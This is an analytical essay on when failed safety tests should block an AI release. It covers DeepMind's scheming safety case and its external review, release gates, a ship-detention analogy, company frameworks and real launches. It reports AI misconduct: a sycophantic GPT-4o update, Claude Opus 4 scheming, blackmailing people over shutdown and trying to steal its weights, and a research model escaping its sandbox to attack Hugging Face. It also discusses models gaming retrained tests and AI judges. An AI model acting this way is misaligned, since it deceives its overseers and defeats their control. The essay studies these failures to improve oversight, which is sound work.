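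Google DeepMind argues in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm through scheming when used inside the company. Scheming means covertly pursuing aims that a model's developers didn't intend. To cause severe harm this way, the model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, which is roughly the ability to understand its own circumstances and act on them. DeepMind tested for both and concluded that the model lacked at least one.

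If a model needs both situational awareness and stealth to cause harm, a worrying result for situational awareness doesn't defeat the safety case as long as the evidence of poor stealth holds up. A strict veto on either test would block release despite that evidence.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for flaws in the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They asked whether each set of results was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false, and found the evidence weaker than it looked. DeepMind ran 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. If each clean result were twice as likely from a model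 without the ability as from a model with it, 11 independent results would multiply the odds in DeepMind's favour by 2,048, but three would multiply them by only eight.

The stealth results had similar problems. Only two of the five tests gave meaningful support, and two others pointed weakly the other way. Barrett and colleagues judged the tests to be moderate evidence that the model performs poorly on tasks like these, but only weak evidence that it lacks the stealth that would matter in real use.

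They also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither incident required anyone to hide anything. If a model could do comparable damage through one change that its overseers accepted, the argument would fail even with perfect evidence that the model is bad at stealth.

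Barrett and colleagues go on to name four ways in which a case built only on tests of the product can fail:

- Developers keep updating their models, and without controlled changes and repeat tests, results for one version guarantee nothing about the next.
- The testing software may be faulty, or a model in use inside the company may be able to tamper with it.
- Commercial pressure may lead the company to weaken its oversight, unless someone has clear authority to veto a decision.
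- The people who write and maintain the case may lack the necessary skills, or work in a culture that puts delivery ahead of safety.

In the reviewers' view, any one of these is enough to undermine confidence in the deployment. A single problem can therefore still block release under an overall argument. If a case needs four independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%. More testing of the product doesn't help much. The reviewers say that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and showing that by testing alone would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

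The review has limits, since a broken argument for safety doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues worked from a published paper and couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a real decision. DeepMind may also have change controls that it didn't describe. The reviewers praise the case as unusually explicit and say that its gaps reflect the state of the field.

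Someone who favours weighing can accept all of this. A missing condition blocks the conclusion because nothing else in the case can replace it, and if the developer finds independent support, it no longer does. That seems more sensible than a list of vetoes written in advance. But a published veto is easy to see, whereas these reviewers needed about four months of combined work to find the weak points in one case. A decision-maker in a hurry could read the same document and be reassured.

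One remedy is to give the veto to people. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes guidelines under which a colleague writes a dissent against each safety case and any senior reviewer can stop the training run. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026), in The Indian Express, notes that these guidelines cover reinforcement learning training and not deployment.

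### A score with floors in it

A composite score leaves out most of this reasoning. Despite its name, Saparning's AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS) is closer to a set of vetoes than to a composite score. It rates a proposed deployment from 0 to 100 on each of five dimensions: risk, alignment, externality (the effects on third parties), control and auditability. In high-risk settings, every rating has to reach its own threshold, which depends on the country and the field of use. Where human safety is involved, the lower end of each confidence interval has to reach the threshold too, so a control rating of 74 with an interval from 68 to 80 would fail a threshold of 70.

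ADAS has five hard floors by default because Saparning argues that high accuracy shouldn't make up for poor control. He allows a weighted sum instead for low-risk administrative uses.

But the floors apply to the five ratings, not to the tests beneath them, and Saparning gives no formula for turning test scores into ratings. If the risk rating were a plain average of 20 tests, 19 scores of 95 and one of 10 would produce 90.75, which passes a threshold of 90. A system could therefore fail one test severely and still meet every floor. Saparning also defines risk confusingly, as the probability and severity of harm. A higher number ought to mean more danger, yet a system has to score above a minimum to pass, so presumably the scale is meant to run the other way. He presents a specification without a trial, so how well the ratings track real harm is unknown.

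### Which evidence can offset a failure

Whether it is reasonable to weigh a severe failure against other things depends mostly on what those things are. A useful test is whether a piece of evidence would change estimates of how often this particular harm will happen or how bad it will be.

| What the developer offers | Does it bear on the same hazard? | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor stops most of the model's dangerous answers | Yes, if testers tried it on those answers | A lower estimate of the harm |
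| Only vetted customers get access | Yes for misuse, hardly at all for a system that exceeds its instructions | A lower estimate of misuse |
| Other public models give the same help | Partly | A lower estimate of the added harm |
| The agent kept to its limits in nine similar tasks | To some extent, if one tendency explains all ten results | A somewhat lower estimate of the harm |
| The system protects personal data very well | No | Nothing about this harm |
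| The system helps many other people | No | An argument that the harm is worth risking |

The case for weighing all the results together is strong for the first four rows, because the developer is making a factual claim that someone can check by testing the monitor, confirming who has access or running more tasks. A rule that ignored such evidence would sometimes hold back a system whose hazard was already under control. The results from the agent's other tasks call for some caution, because the tenth task may have been the only one that gave it a reason to overstep.

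The last two rows face the veto supporters' objection that a good result on one hazard cannot make up for a bad result on another. To offset a missed suicide risk with good privacy, someone would have to decide how many protected records are worth one missed warning, and no test can determine that number. The benefits to other people still matter, since delay does harm too, but weighing them against a grave harm is a moral choice.

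Even a developer who counts only evidence about the same hazard has to decide how much remaining risk to accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists the consistent use of criteria for accepting risk across companies as an unsolved problem. Two developers could agree that the health chatbot will let through about one dangerous answer in ten million conversations and still disagree about whether to release it.

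## The case for a block that can be lifted, as with detained ships

Two developers who disagree about how much remaining risk to accept still need a rule for what happens to the system in the meantime. A conditional block keeps the system unreleased until its developer shows that the hazard is gone or confined.

Supporters of a conditional block agree with supporters of a strict veto that only evidence about the same hazard should count. Like people who want to weigh all the results, they think this evidence can include the safeguards around the model. A strict veto holds until the system passes the test it failed, but a conditional block can also end if the developer makes the failure harmless without changing the model.

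A severe failure also shifts the burden of proof to the developer. It is no longer enough to argue that nobody has shown the system to be dangerous; the developer has to show that it is safe in this respect. If the evidence is unclear, the release stays blocked. Anthropic followed similar logic in May 2025, when it switched to stricter protections before it had proof of a high risk.

A block that can end also makes the hazard judgement less final. A tester who isn't sure whether a failure counts as severe can stop the release without ending the product, and if the tester is wrong, the developer loses only the time it takes to show that the system is safe. That could be a day for a faulty filter. If nobody knows how to remove or confine the hazard, the block could last forever and work just like a veto, so the strength of this position depends on its rules for ending a block.

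### Blocking in software

Protom, an Italian IT company, uses a release gate called AGO to test chatbots that look up a client's documents before they answer. As *AGO AI Quality Gate* explains, the consultants give each measure one of three modes. In observe mode, a failure appears in the report but changes nothing. In review mode, it sends the case to a consultant. In block mode, a single failure stops the new version, so a chatbot that leaks a password in one case out of 200 isn't released even if it passes the other 199.

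A fixed list of critical failures overrides these modes, so a failure on the list blocks the version even if someone has set its measure to "observe" by mistake. The list includes leaked personal data and passwords, signs of prompt injection, forbidden phrases, answers based on the wrong source or an outdated document, and output in the wrong format.

Under the list, a formatting error blocks release just as a leaked password does. That would be absurd if the block were permanent, but it is tolerable for successive versions of the same product, because a developer can usually fix the format and try again the same afternoon. A block that can be lifted can therefore cover more failures than a permanent one, provided most of them are quick to fix.

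AGO is more cautious about measures that depend on an AI judge. These usually start in review mode, and consultants can switch them to block mode only after comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. The comparison must cover at least 100 cases if its result will be used to support decisions. A consultant reviews every case that the software doesn't pass. The software can therefore stop a version by itself, but a person decides what to do next.

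The published design specifies precisely how a block starts, but it has no rule for what should satisfy that person, so ending the block is a matter of judgement. Protom's staff also wrote the paper, and they tested the AI judges and the statistics separately but did not test the whole gate.

### How inspectors decide to detain a ship

Ship inspectors have written rules for when to impose a block and when to lift it. Under port state control, a country inspects foreign ships that visit its ports. *Port State Control*, a guide from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, calls this a "second line of defence", since the main responsibility for a ship lies with its flag State, the country where it is registered. Maritime authorities in Europe and the north Atlantic work together under a 1982 agreement called the Paris MoU, and carry out about 45 inspections a day, according to its *Annual Report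 for 2025* (2026). Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) puts the 2025 detention rate at 4.18%, or nearly two ships a day at that pace.

Three sets of rules on detaining ships overlap. *Directive 2009/16/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) binds EU countries. The Paris MoU's *Detention and Action Taken* (2026) guides individual inspectors. The IMO's procedures apply worldwide but aren't mandatory. The IMO adopted the current version, resolution A.1206(34), in December 2025 to replace A.1185(33) from 2023.

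An inspection starts with the ship's certificates and, in the EU, a look at its general condition. The inspector examines the ship in more detail if there are "clear grounds", such as a ship that doesn't match its papers or a crew that doesn't know essential procedures. Most defects don't lead to detention. The inspector can give the master 14 days to fix a minor one, or require a repair before departure without coming back to check it.

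The Paris MoU gives inspectors two main criteria for detaining a ship. Under the first, if a ship is unsafe to go to sea, the inspector detains it at the first inspection, even if it isn't due to leave for a week. Under the second, the inspector detains a ship if its defects are serious enough that an inspector should come back to check the repairs before it sails. The second criterion is a clever way to define severity because it replaces a vague question about how bad a defect is with a practical one about whether inspectors can take the owner's word that it has been fixed.

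To apply these criteria, the inspector makes 14 assessments. Two are about whether the ship has valid documents and the required crew. The other 12 are about what the ship and its crew can do on the coming voyage. They need to be able to navigate, handle the cargo, run the engine room, keep the ship moving and steering, and keep it stable and watertight. In an emergency, they need to be able to fight a fire anywhere on board, call for help, and abandon ship quickly and rescue people. They also need to be able to prevent pollution, keep conditions on board safe and healthy, and provide as much information as possible after an accident. If any answer is no, the inspector should "strongly" consider detention, taking all the defects into account.

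In these assessments, a broken part matters because of what the ship can no longer do without it. The planned voyage also matters, because a defect that is tolerable on a short coastal trip may not be on an Atlantic crossing. A release decision could likewise depend on what a failed test means for the system's planned use.

The guideline then lists defects that "may warrant" detention, grouped by international convention. The defects include steering gear that doesn't work, an overloaded ship, missing lifesaving equipment and an unauthorised pipe for discharging oil. The Paris MoU warns inspectors not to treat its procedures as a checklist, and describes the listed defects as examples. The exception is the convention on crew training and watchkeeping, where the listed defects are the only grounds for detention.

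The IMO's 2025 procedures put more weight on whether a ship's crew can use its equipment. According to the Panama Maritime Authority's *Procedure for Port State Control (PSC), 2025 amendments* (2026), inspectors may now detain a ship if a crew member can't operate a safety or environmental system, even if the system works. The Bahamas Maritime Authority, in *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026), tells shipowners to expect much less tolerance for compliance that exists only on paper. The equivalent in an AI release would be a monitor that raises the right alarms at a company where nobody knows how to respond.

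### Several rules in one scheme

Detention is often a judgement call, but EU law requires the authority to detain a ship if its mandatory voyage data recorder (the ship's version of an aircraft's black box) doesn't work. In the Paris MoU's guideline, the recorder is only an example in the last of the 14 assessments.

One reason to be strictest about a ship's recorder, even though it doesn't keep anyone afloat, is that without it investigators may never learn why a ship sank. A strict rule also suits a question that is easy to answer, and inspectors are less likely to disagree about whether a recorder works than about whether corrosion is serious. For AI systems, a similar rule would suit the logs that record what an agent did.

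For other defects, the inspector must judge whether they are "clearly hazardous" to safety, health or the environment. If they are, EU law requires the authority to detain the ship or stop the operation concerned. Several lesser defects can also justify detention together, even if none would alone. Judging an AI system's failures one at a time would miss such combinations. For instance, a chatbot might miss some signs of crisis, and its monitor might be slow to alert staff. Even if neither failure is severe alone, together they could leave a suicidal user without help for hours.

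The European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2009/16/EC* (2024) even uses a weighted score. A ship gets points for features that suggest risk, and five or more make it high-risk. An oil tanker gets one point for its type and another if it is more than 12 years old. If its flag State and the company that runs it both have poor records, it gets two more for each, for a total of six. Inspectors then have to examine it at least every six months, while a low-risk ship can go three years between regular inspections.

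The score affects how often and how thoroughly inspectors look at a ship, but they can still detain one with a good score, even a new ship from an excellent company, if its steering fails. This seems a sensible way to combine an aggregate score with a block. AI evaluators with limited time could use a score to choose which systems to test hardest, and then judge each severe failure separately.

EU countries have until July 2027 to put the 2024 changes into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/3099* (2024). The changes replaced the old scoring table but kept the detention criteria, and they restated the rule on data recorders without altering its effect.

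### How a detention ends

EU law allows an authority to end a ship's detention only when the hazard is gone or the authority has established that the ship can sail safely, if necessary under conditions. Under the amended directive, an appeal doesn't suspend the detention. An owner can claim compensation for an undue detention, but has to prove the claim. The authority may not consider port congestion when it detains or releases a ship. A similar rule for AI would forbid whoever lifts a block from considering the launch date.

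When a ship is in very poor condition, the authority can go further and suspend the inspection. The inspector doesn't have to find every defect for the owner, and the inspection stays suspended until the flag State and the bodies that certified the ship have made sure it meets the rules. Testers who kept finding severe failures in an AI system could likewise stop testing and send it back, so that the developer didn't rely on them to debug it for free.

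The simplest way to end a detention is to repair the defect in port. The authority must then verify the repair, preferably in person. If a full repair has to wait, the inspector can accept a temporary one with a deadline, or a temporary arrangement that does the same job. The Paris MoU gives the example of crew members keeping watch in the engine room until the fire detectors work again.

A ship can also sail to an agreed repair port, or leave under conditions set by its flag State. The inspector should accept those conditions only if the flag State has given proper weight to safety. This reliance on the flag State is the weakest point in the scheme, since it may not want to upset a shipowner who pays to register there. If only the cargo equipment is faulty, the inspector may be able to stop the cargo work without detaining the ship.

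These rules leave some doubt about how safe a ship must be before it can sail. The directive allows a ship to leave if there is no "risk" to the people on board or to other ships. Under the Paris MoU, the test is whether the ship can sail without unreasonable danger. No voyage is free of risk, so inspectors presumably apply something closer to the second standard. AI evaluators would have to do the same, because their tests can't show that the risk is zero.

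The scheme also punishes owners who abuse it. If a ship sails without meeting the authority's conditions, or leaves for a repair yard and never arrives, EU countries must refuse it entry to their ports for at least 12 months. They must also ban a ship after its third detention within two years, or within three years if its flag State has a poor record. The first ban for repeated detentions lasts at least three months and later ones last longer, so an owner can't keep repairing a neglected ship just well enough to leave.

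### A failed emergency generator

Suppose a cargo ship calls at Rotterdam on its way across the Atlantic. Its certificates are in order, but the log shows no test of the emergency generator for four months, and the engineer on duty isn't sure how to start it. Under the rules described above, that gives the inspector clear grounds to look more closely. She asks the crew to start the generator, and they can't.

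The generator is meant to power essential equipment if the main power fails. Its failure is on the list of detainable deficiencies, so the inspector may detain the ship but doesn't have to. She considers that if a fire cut the main power in mid-ocean, the crew might have to fight it and launch the lifeboats in the dark. At least two of the 14 assessments therefore look bad, and she would want to see the generator running before the ship left. She detains the ship, although it isn't due to sail for five days, and the authority informs the flag State in writing.

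The crew then find the starter battery is dead. They fit a new one, the generator starts while the inspector watches, and she records the defect as fixed. The repair might take an hour.

But she may be more worried about the four months without a test. International rules require the company that operates a ship to have a system for managing safety, and an inspector can treat a defect as evidence that this system isn't working, in which case a new battery wouldn't be enough. If she judges the system's failure serious, she can detain the ship on that ground alone, and the flag State has to audit the company's safety management before the ship can leave. If she judges the failure real but less serious, the company gets three months to correct it.

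Now suppose the problem is a cracked fuel pump and the replacement is two weeks away. The inspector could accept a hired generator as a temporary substitute, if it can supply the same equipment, and set a deadline for the full repair. She could let the ship sail to a repair port, perhaps only in good weather and close to the coast. Or she could accept suitable conditions from the flag State. A note from the ship's classification society, which checks its structure and machinery, wouldn't be enough on its own, because emergency power is a legal requirement.

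### The same steps for a chatbot

The table applies these steps to the health chatbot from the previous section, which gets 2% of questions about doses dangerously wrong.

| Step | Ship | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to look closer | The log shows no recent generator tests | The developer's report has no results for rare drugs |
| Test | The crew can't start the generator | Testers get dangerous answers about doses |
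| Hazard judgement | Should an inspector see the repair before the ship sails? | Should an outsider check the repair before release? |
| Block | The inspector detains the ship | The developer puts the release on hold |
| Wider cause | The flag State audits the company's safety management | Reviewers ask why the developer's own tests missed the problem |
| Repair | The generator starts while the inspector watches | The retrained model passes a new test |
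| Temporary substitute | A hired generator supplies the power | A pharmacist approves every answer about doses |
| Conditions | The ship sails only to a repair port | Only clinicians can use the chatbot |
| One operation stopped | The cargo work stops but the ship can sail | The chatbot refuses all questions about doses |
| Breach of conditions | EU ports refuse the ship for a year or more | Depends on whether anyone outside the company can impose a penalty |

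The first few rows apply quite well to AI. The question about the hazard judgement may even be more useful for AI than for ships, since testers could answer it without agreeing on exactly how much harm a failure might cause. Any failure too serious to leave to the developer's assurance should block the release.

The comparison with ships is weaker for conditional releases. A ship on its way to a repair port has a destination and an arrival date, so other authorities can easily tell if it doesn't turn up. A chatbot on limited release has neither, and access meant only for clinicians could slowly widen to anyone who ticks a box. A condition on an AI release therefore needs an end date and someone to check it. Conditions on later use also have little effect once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), because nobody can recall the copies.

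Who lifts the block also matters. A port inspector doesn't work for the shipowner and gains nothing if the ship sails on time. When a developer lifts its own block, the people checking the repair may work for the company that wants to launch.

The biggest difference between a ship and an AI model is in the repair. The inspector tests the generator by making it do its job, and a new battery doesn't affect the steering. A test of an AI model only samples what people might ask it, and retraining can change its answers to questions unrelated to the failure.

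### Retraining against the failed test

Suppose the dose test covered ten common drugs, which account for a quarter of real questions about doses. The developer trains the chatbot on the correct answers for those ten until it makes no errors on the test. If it still gets 2% of questions about other drugs dangerously wrong, the number of dangerous answers in a year falls only from about 200 to 150, despite the perfect score.

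The developer isn't necessarily cheating, since training a model on the examples it got wrong is a normal way to improve it, and for those ten drugs the improvement is real. But once the developer has trained the model on the test questions, its answers to them no longer show how it does on anything else. A shipowner can play a similar trick by borrowing a good battery for the inspection, though the generator does still start.

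The repaired chatbot therefore has to pass a test of many questions that the developer hasn't seen, including some about other drugs. If it gives 300 answers without a dangerous error, testers can rule out only error rates above about 1%, which is half the rate that caused the block. To rule out rates above 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 such answers.

Repeated attempts make a pass less convincing. AGO compares a new version with the old one by estimating

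ρ = P(p_new < p_old − 0.03),

which is the probability that the new version's pass rate is more than three percentage points lower. In its stricter setting, the gate sends a version to review if ρ is at least 0.4 and blocks it at 0.8. In simulations with 50 test cases, it passed 34.5% of versions that were really five points worse, compared with 38.1% for a simple comparison of pass rates, as *AGO AI Quality Gate* reports. That is a small improvement on a poor result. If the developer could submit an equally bad version three times, with new cases each time, the chance that it passed at least once would be

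1 − (1 − 0.345)³ ≈ 0.72.

Someone should therefore count the attempts, and each new attempt should face a stricter test than the last. Larger tests help but don't solve the problem, since with 200 cases the gate still passed 22.2% of the worse versions.

Changing the judge can also make a system look repaired. Protom's staff gave two AI judges the same 1,200 answers and asked them to spot those that the source documents didn't support. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a cheap judge scored 0.603 and a stronger one scored 0.783. The cheap judge's explanations looked plausible, so its output gave no sign that it was less reliable. A developer who switched from the stronger judge to the cheap one could make some failures disappear without changing the chatbot. AGO guards against this by tying each check of a judge to the exact model, instructions and threshold, so consultants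 who switch to another judge model or version have to check the judge again.

Even an unchanged judge becomes less reliable if the developer trains against it, because the model may learn to give answers the judge rates highly rather than true ones. The stronger judge scored only 0.62 on legal contracts, so a model trained against it would have many errors to exploit. Experts should read at least some of the repaired answers.

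Retraining can also cause new failures. A chatbot that has learned to avoid suggesting dangerous doses might refuse to discuss medicines, even when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed some pills. The other safety tests therefore need repeating on the exact version the developer wants to release. Ships rarely need this kind of retesting, because repairing a generator doesn't alter the hull.

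A developer can make a repair more convincing by explaining the cause of the failure. Suppose it concludes that the chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms. If so, the errors should occur mostly with drugs taken in micrograms, and a real repair should remove them even for drugs that weren't in the training examples. Testers can check both predictions. If the errors persist for drugs outside the training examples, the developer has either misunderstood the cause or fixed only part of it. The ship inspector does something similar when she asks about the four months of missing tests.

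Confining the hazard is often easier to verify than removing it. If an agent sometimes makes wrong payments, the developer can take away its access to the payment system, and testers can confirm that it has no other way to pay. They don't have to predict how the model will behave. But the product then does less, and the dangerous task is sometimes the one that customers want.

Confinement is also the better option when a model may recognise that it is being tested. New test questions don't help much in that case, so however often the developer retrains the model, there will be little evidence that the failure has been fixed. The block should stay in place unless the developer can limit what the model is able to do.

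Where new tests can work, someone other than the developer has to write the questions and keep them secret. That person also has to replace them after each failed attempt, because a developer that learns what went wrong will start training on it.

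## What company rules and the law require, and what happened at real releases

A block on release is useful only if it stops a company that wants to launch. The big AI developers have written policies on when they would hold a model back, and lawmakers have begun to build on those policies. A few launches since 2025 show how the companies responded to bad test results.

### The rules on paper

OpenAI has three relevant texts. The current version of its Preparedness Framework, the second, dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation. Its November 2026 post covers the path from training to release.

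Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy as version 3.0 early in 2026, and the blogger thezvi reviewed it in detail in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and New York has its own law, the RAISE Act.

| Text | What holds a model back | What lets it go ahead | Kind of rule |
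|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, High level | The model reaches the level | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Conditional block |
| The same framework, Critical level | The model reaches the level, and OpenAI has to "halt further development" | OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | Conditional block that starts before release |
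| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | The remaining risk is too high, and the model is "not deployed unless" OpenAI adds safeguards | The remaining risk falls to an acceptable level | Conditional block |
| OpenAI's post of November 2026 | The model hasn't passed "a safety review" for the next stage | The "combined protections are sufficient" | Conditional block, decided by weighing |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0, as thezvi reads it | No fixed result | A "strong argument" and approval from senior leaders | Weighing |
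| Google DeepMind's framework | The model reaches a critical capability level | An internal body accepts the safety case for that level | Conditional block |
| EU code of practice | The developer doesn't find the risks acceptable | The developer finds them acceptable under criteria it set beforehand | Conditional block |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No test result | The developer publishes a framework and reports incidents | None of the three |

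None of these is a strict veto. In most of them a dangerous result stops the release and good enough safeguards allow it again.

These rules require more judgement than the last column suggests. Under both of OpenAI's frameworks, deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". A worrying score doesn't block a release by itself, since people first consider how good the test was and what else they know. To lift a block, people must also judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Staff set a target for each safeguard at each launch, but the framework contains no figure. An outsider can't tell from the text which results would stop a launch.

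OpenAI leans towards caution when it can't rule out that a model is over a threshold. According to the Frontier Governance Framework, the company has treated such models as over the threshold even without direct evidence.

OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on a release. It appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and can decide without them. Under the written rules, the group can't "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decision, so it holds the only veto that the chief executive doesn't control.

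OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These are real limits, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

The Frontier Governance Framework covers much smaller harms than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Neither framework relies much on blocking release to address manipulation. The older Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to other policies, and the Frontier Governance Framework treats manipulation as a risk that monitoring after release may handle best.

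### Promises that are hard to break

Anthropic's new policy is the loosest of the company texts, at least on thezvi's reading. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change the contents at any time. He thinks the most important parts are a risk report every three to six months, a roadmap of planned safety work, and points at which top executives, the board or the trust that appoints some board members can veto a big advance. These vetoes aren't tied to any particular test result. He believes the rewrite broke earlier promises, but he also expects Anthropic to do mostly what it thinks is right.

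A law could make such promises firmer. Companies that sign the EU's code agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they agree to reduce the risks, restrict the model or keep it off the market. But each company sets its own criteria and judges the result, so a company with lax criteria can comply and still release a risky model.

New York came closest to blocking unsafe releases by law. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have banned a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendments dropped that ban and brought the law nearer to California's, which relies on published frameworks and incident reports. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling,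 Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. It would be hard to fine a developer for not pausing if it had promised only to "consider" a pause.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies AI risk management, graded the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard can't fully explain the low scores.

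Stelling and colleagues assessed whether companies commit to pausing development or deployment if they can't reach the level of protection they have set for themselves. Most companies instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it wasn't clear who had the final decision or a veto. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which Stelling and colleagues fear could let standards fall at all companies at once.

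The grades assess written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy. They also predate OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which is more flexible than the version that received the top score.

### GPT-4o and the uneasy testers

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company launched it anyway. The new version flattered people alarmingly, praising bad ideas and feeding users' doubts and anger. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later admitted that launching it had been the wrong call.

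A veto on failed tests wouldn't have prevented this, because OpenAI had no launch test for flattery that the model could fail. The only warning was a feeling that something was wrong, and OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers. Averaging the test results wouldn't have helped either, because nobody had scored that feeling. A tester could have stopped the launch if they'd had the right to say that the model wasn't ready and make OpenAI find out why. OpenAI drew a similar lesson and promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when it couldn't measure them well.

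The Preparedness Framework did not help here. OpenAI had published the second version earlier the same month and had moved persuasion out of it. Flattery was also unlikely to meet the framework's definition of harm, which starts at thousands of deaths.

### Claude Opus 4 and the advice not to deploy

Apollo Research gave a much clearer warning about Claude Opus 4. It tested an early version for Anthropic and found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates when deception helped it reach its goal. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even inside the company. Anthropic had seen similar problems and attributed them largely to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It changed the training and released a later version in May 2025.

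Anthropic described the later version as the best coding model in the world. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's own finding of "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions". The model had tried to blackmail people who it believed were about to shut it down, and to steal its own weights. Anthropic decided that this wasn't a major new risk and released the model with the stricter protections it switched on that month.

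In this case, outside testers found something serious in time for Anthropic to act on it, which is valuable even without a veto. The sequence of severe failure, repair and release resembles a conditional block that worked, but Apollo could only advise, and Anthropic relied mainly on its own tests to decide that the repair was good enough. It is also unclear how much the advice changed. Developers normally keep training a model after an early version, so Anthropic might never have shipped the version Apollo tested, even without the advice.

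Newman and colleagues think companies shouldn't decide alone what is safe enough, and want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds. Their other example is Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, which Google released in March 2025. Google reported that the model had crossed an "early warning alert threshold" for help with cyberattacks. An early warning is meant to come before the actual limit is reached, so this wasn't a breach, but it shows how a company can add a threshold that a model may cross without any effect on its release.

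### GPT-6 Astra and the word "halt"

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's strictest rule. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company was already dealing with an incident from July, when one of its research models escaped its isolation during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

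The evidence on Astra soon became stronger. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently published flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it took over a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI rated it Critical.

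Several other results were good. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also gave the models the hardest tasks from the July test to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

OpenAI's leadership concluded that the safeguards were sufficient, and the company released Astra on 3 September. It gave the strongest cybersecurity features only to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI warned that its filters would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

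Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how strictly one reads it. At the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a plan to "slow down development", which is closer to what happened. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Smaller training and testing continued under stricter controls.

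A defender could answer that the duty to halt began only with the formal rating on 1 September, when the safeguards were ready. That would make the rule nearly empty, because OpenAI would have declared the line crossed and the conditions for release met in the same announcement. The better defence is that OpenAI acted in August on a suspicion, before it had to, even though this slowed its research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20% of the computing being monitored, and describes "great cost and delays" to research. No law seems to have forced the delay either, since a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily.

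The standard for ending the stop is weaker. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model became Critical. In August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion, it announced that it would revise the framework and extend it across training and deployment. It then judged the September release under the existing framework. Its announcement says the safeguards had to keep attackers from using Astra for serious attacks and quickly contain unauthorised actions by the model, but it doesn't give a threshold for meeting either requirement.

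Without a pass mark, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether refusing 91.5% of jailbreaks was enough. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with eight tries would get past the refusals at least once about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, and separate filters and account checks back up the refusals, so the true risk may be far lower. The decision therefore rested on OpenAI's own judgement of how well all the layers worked together.

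*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and a model that stayed unreleased

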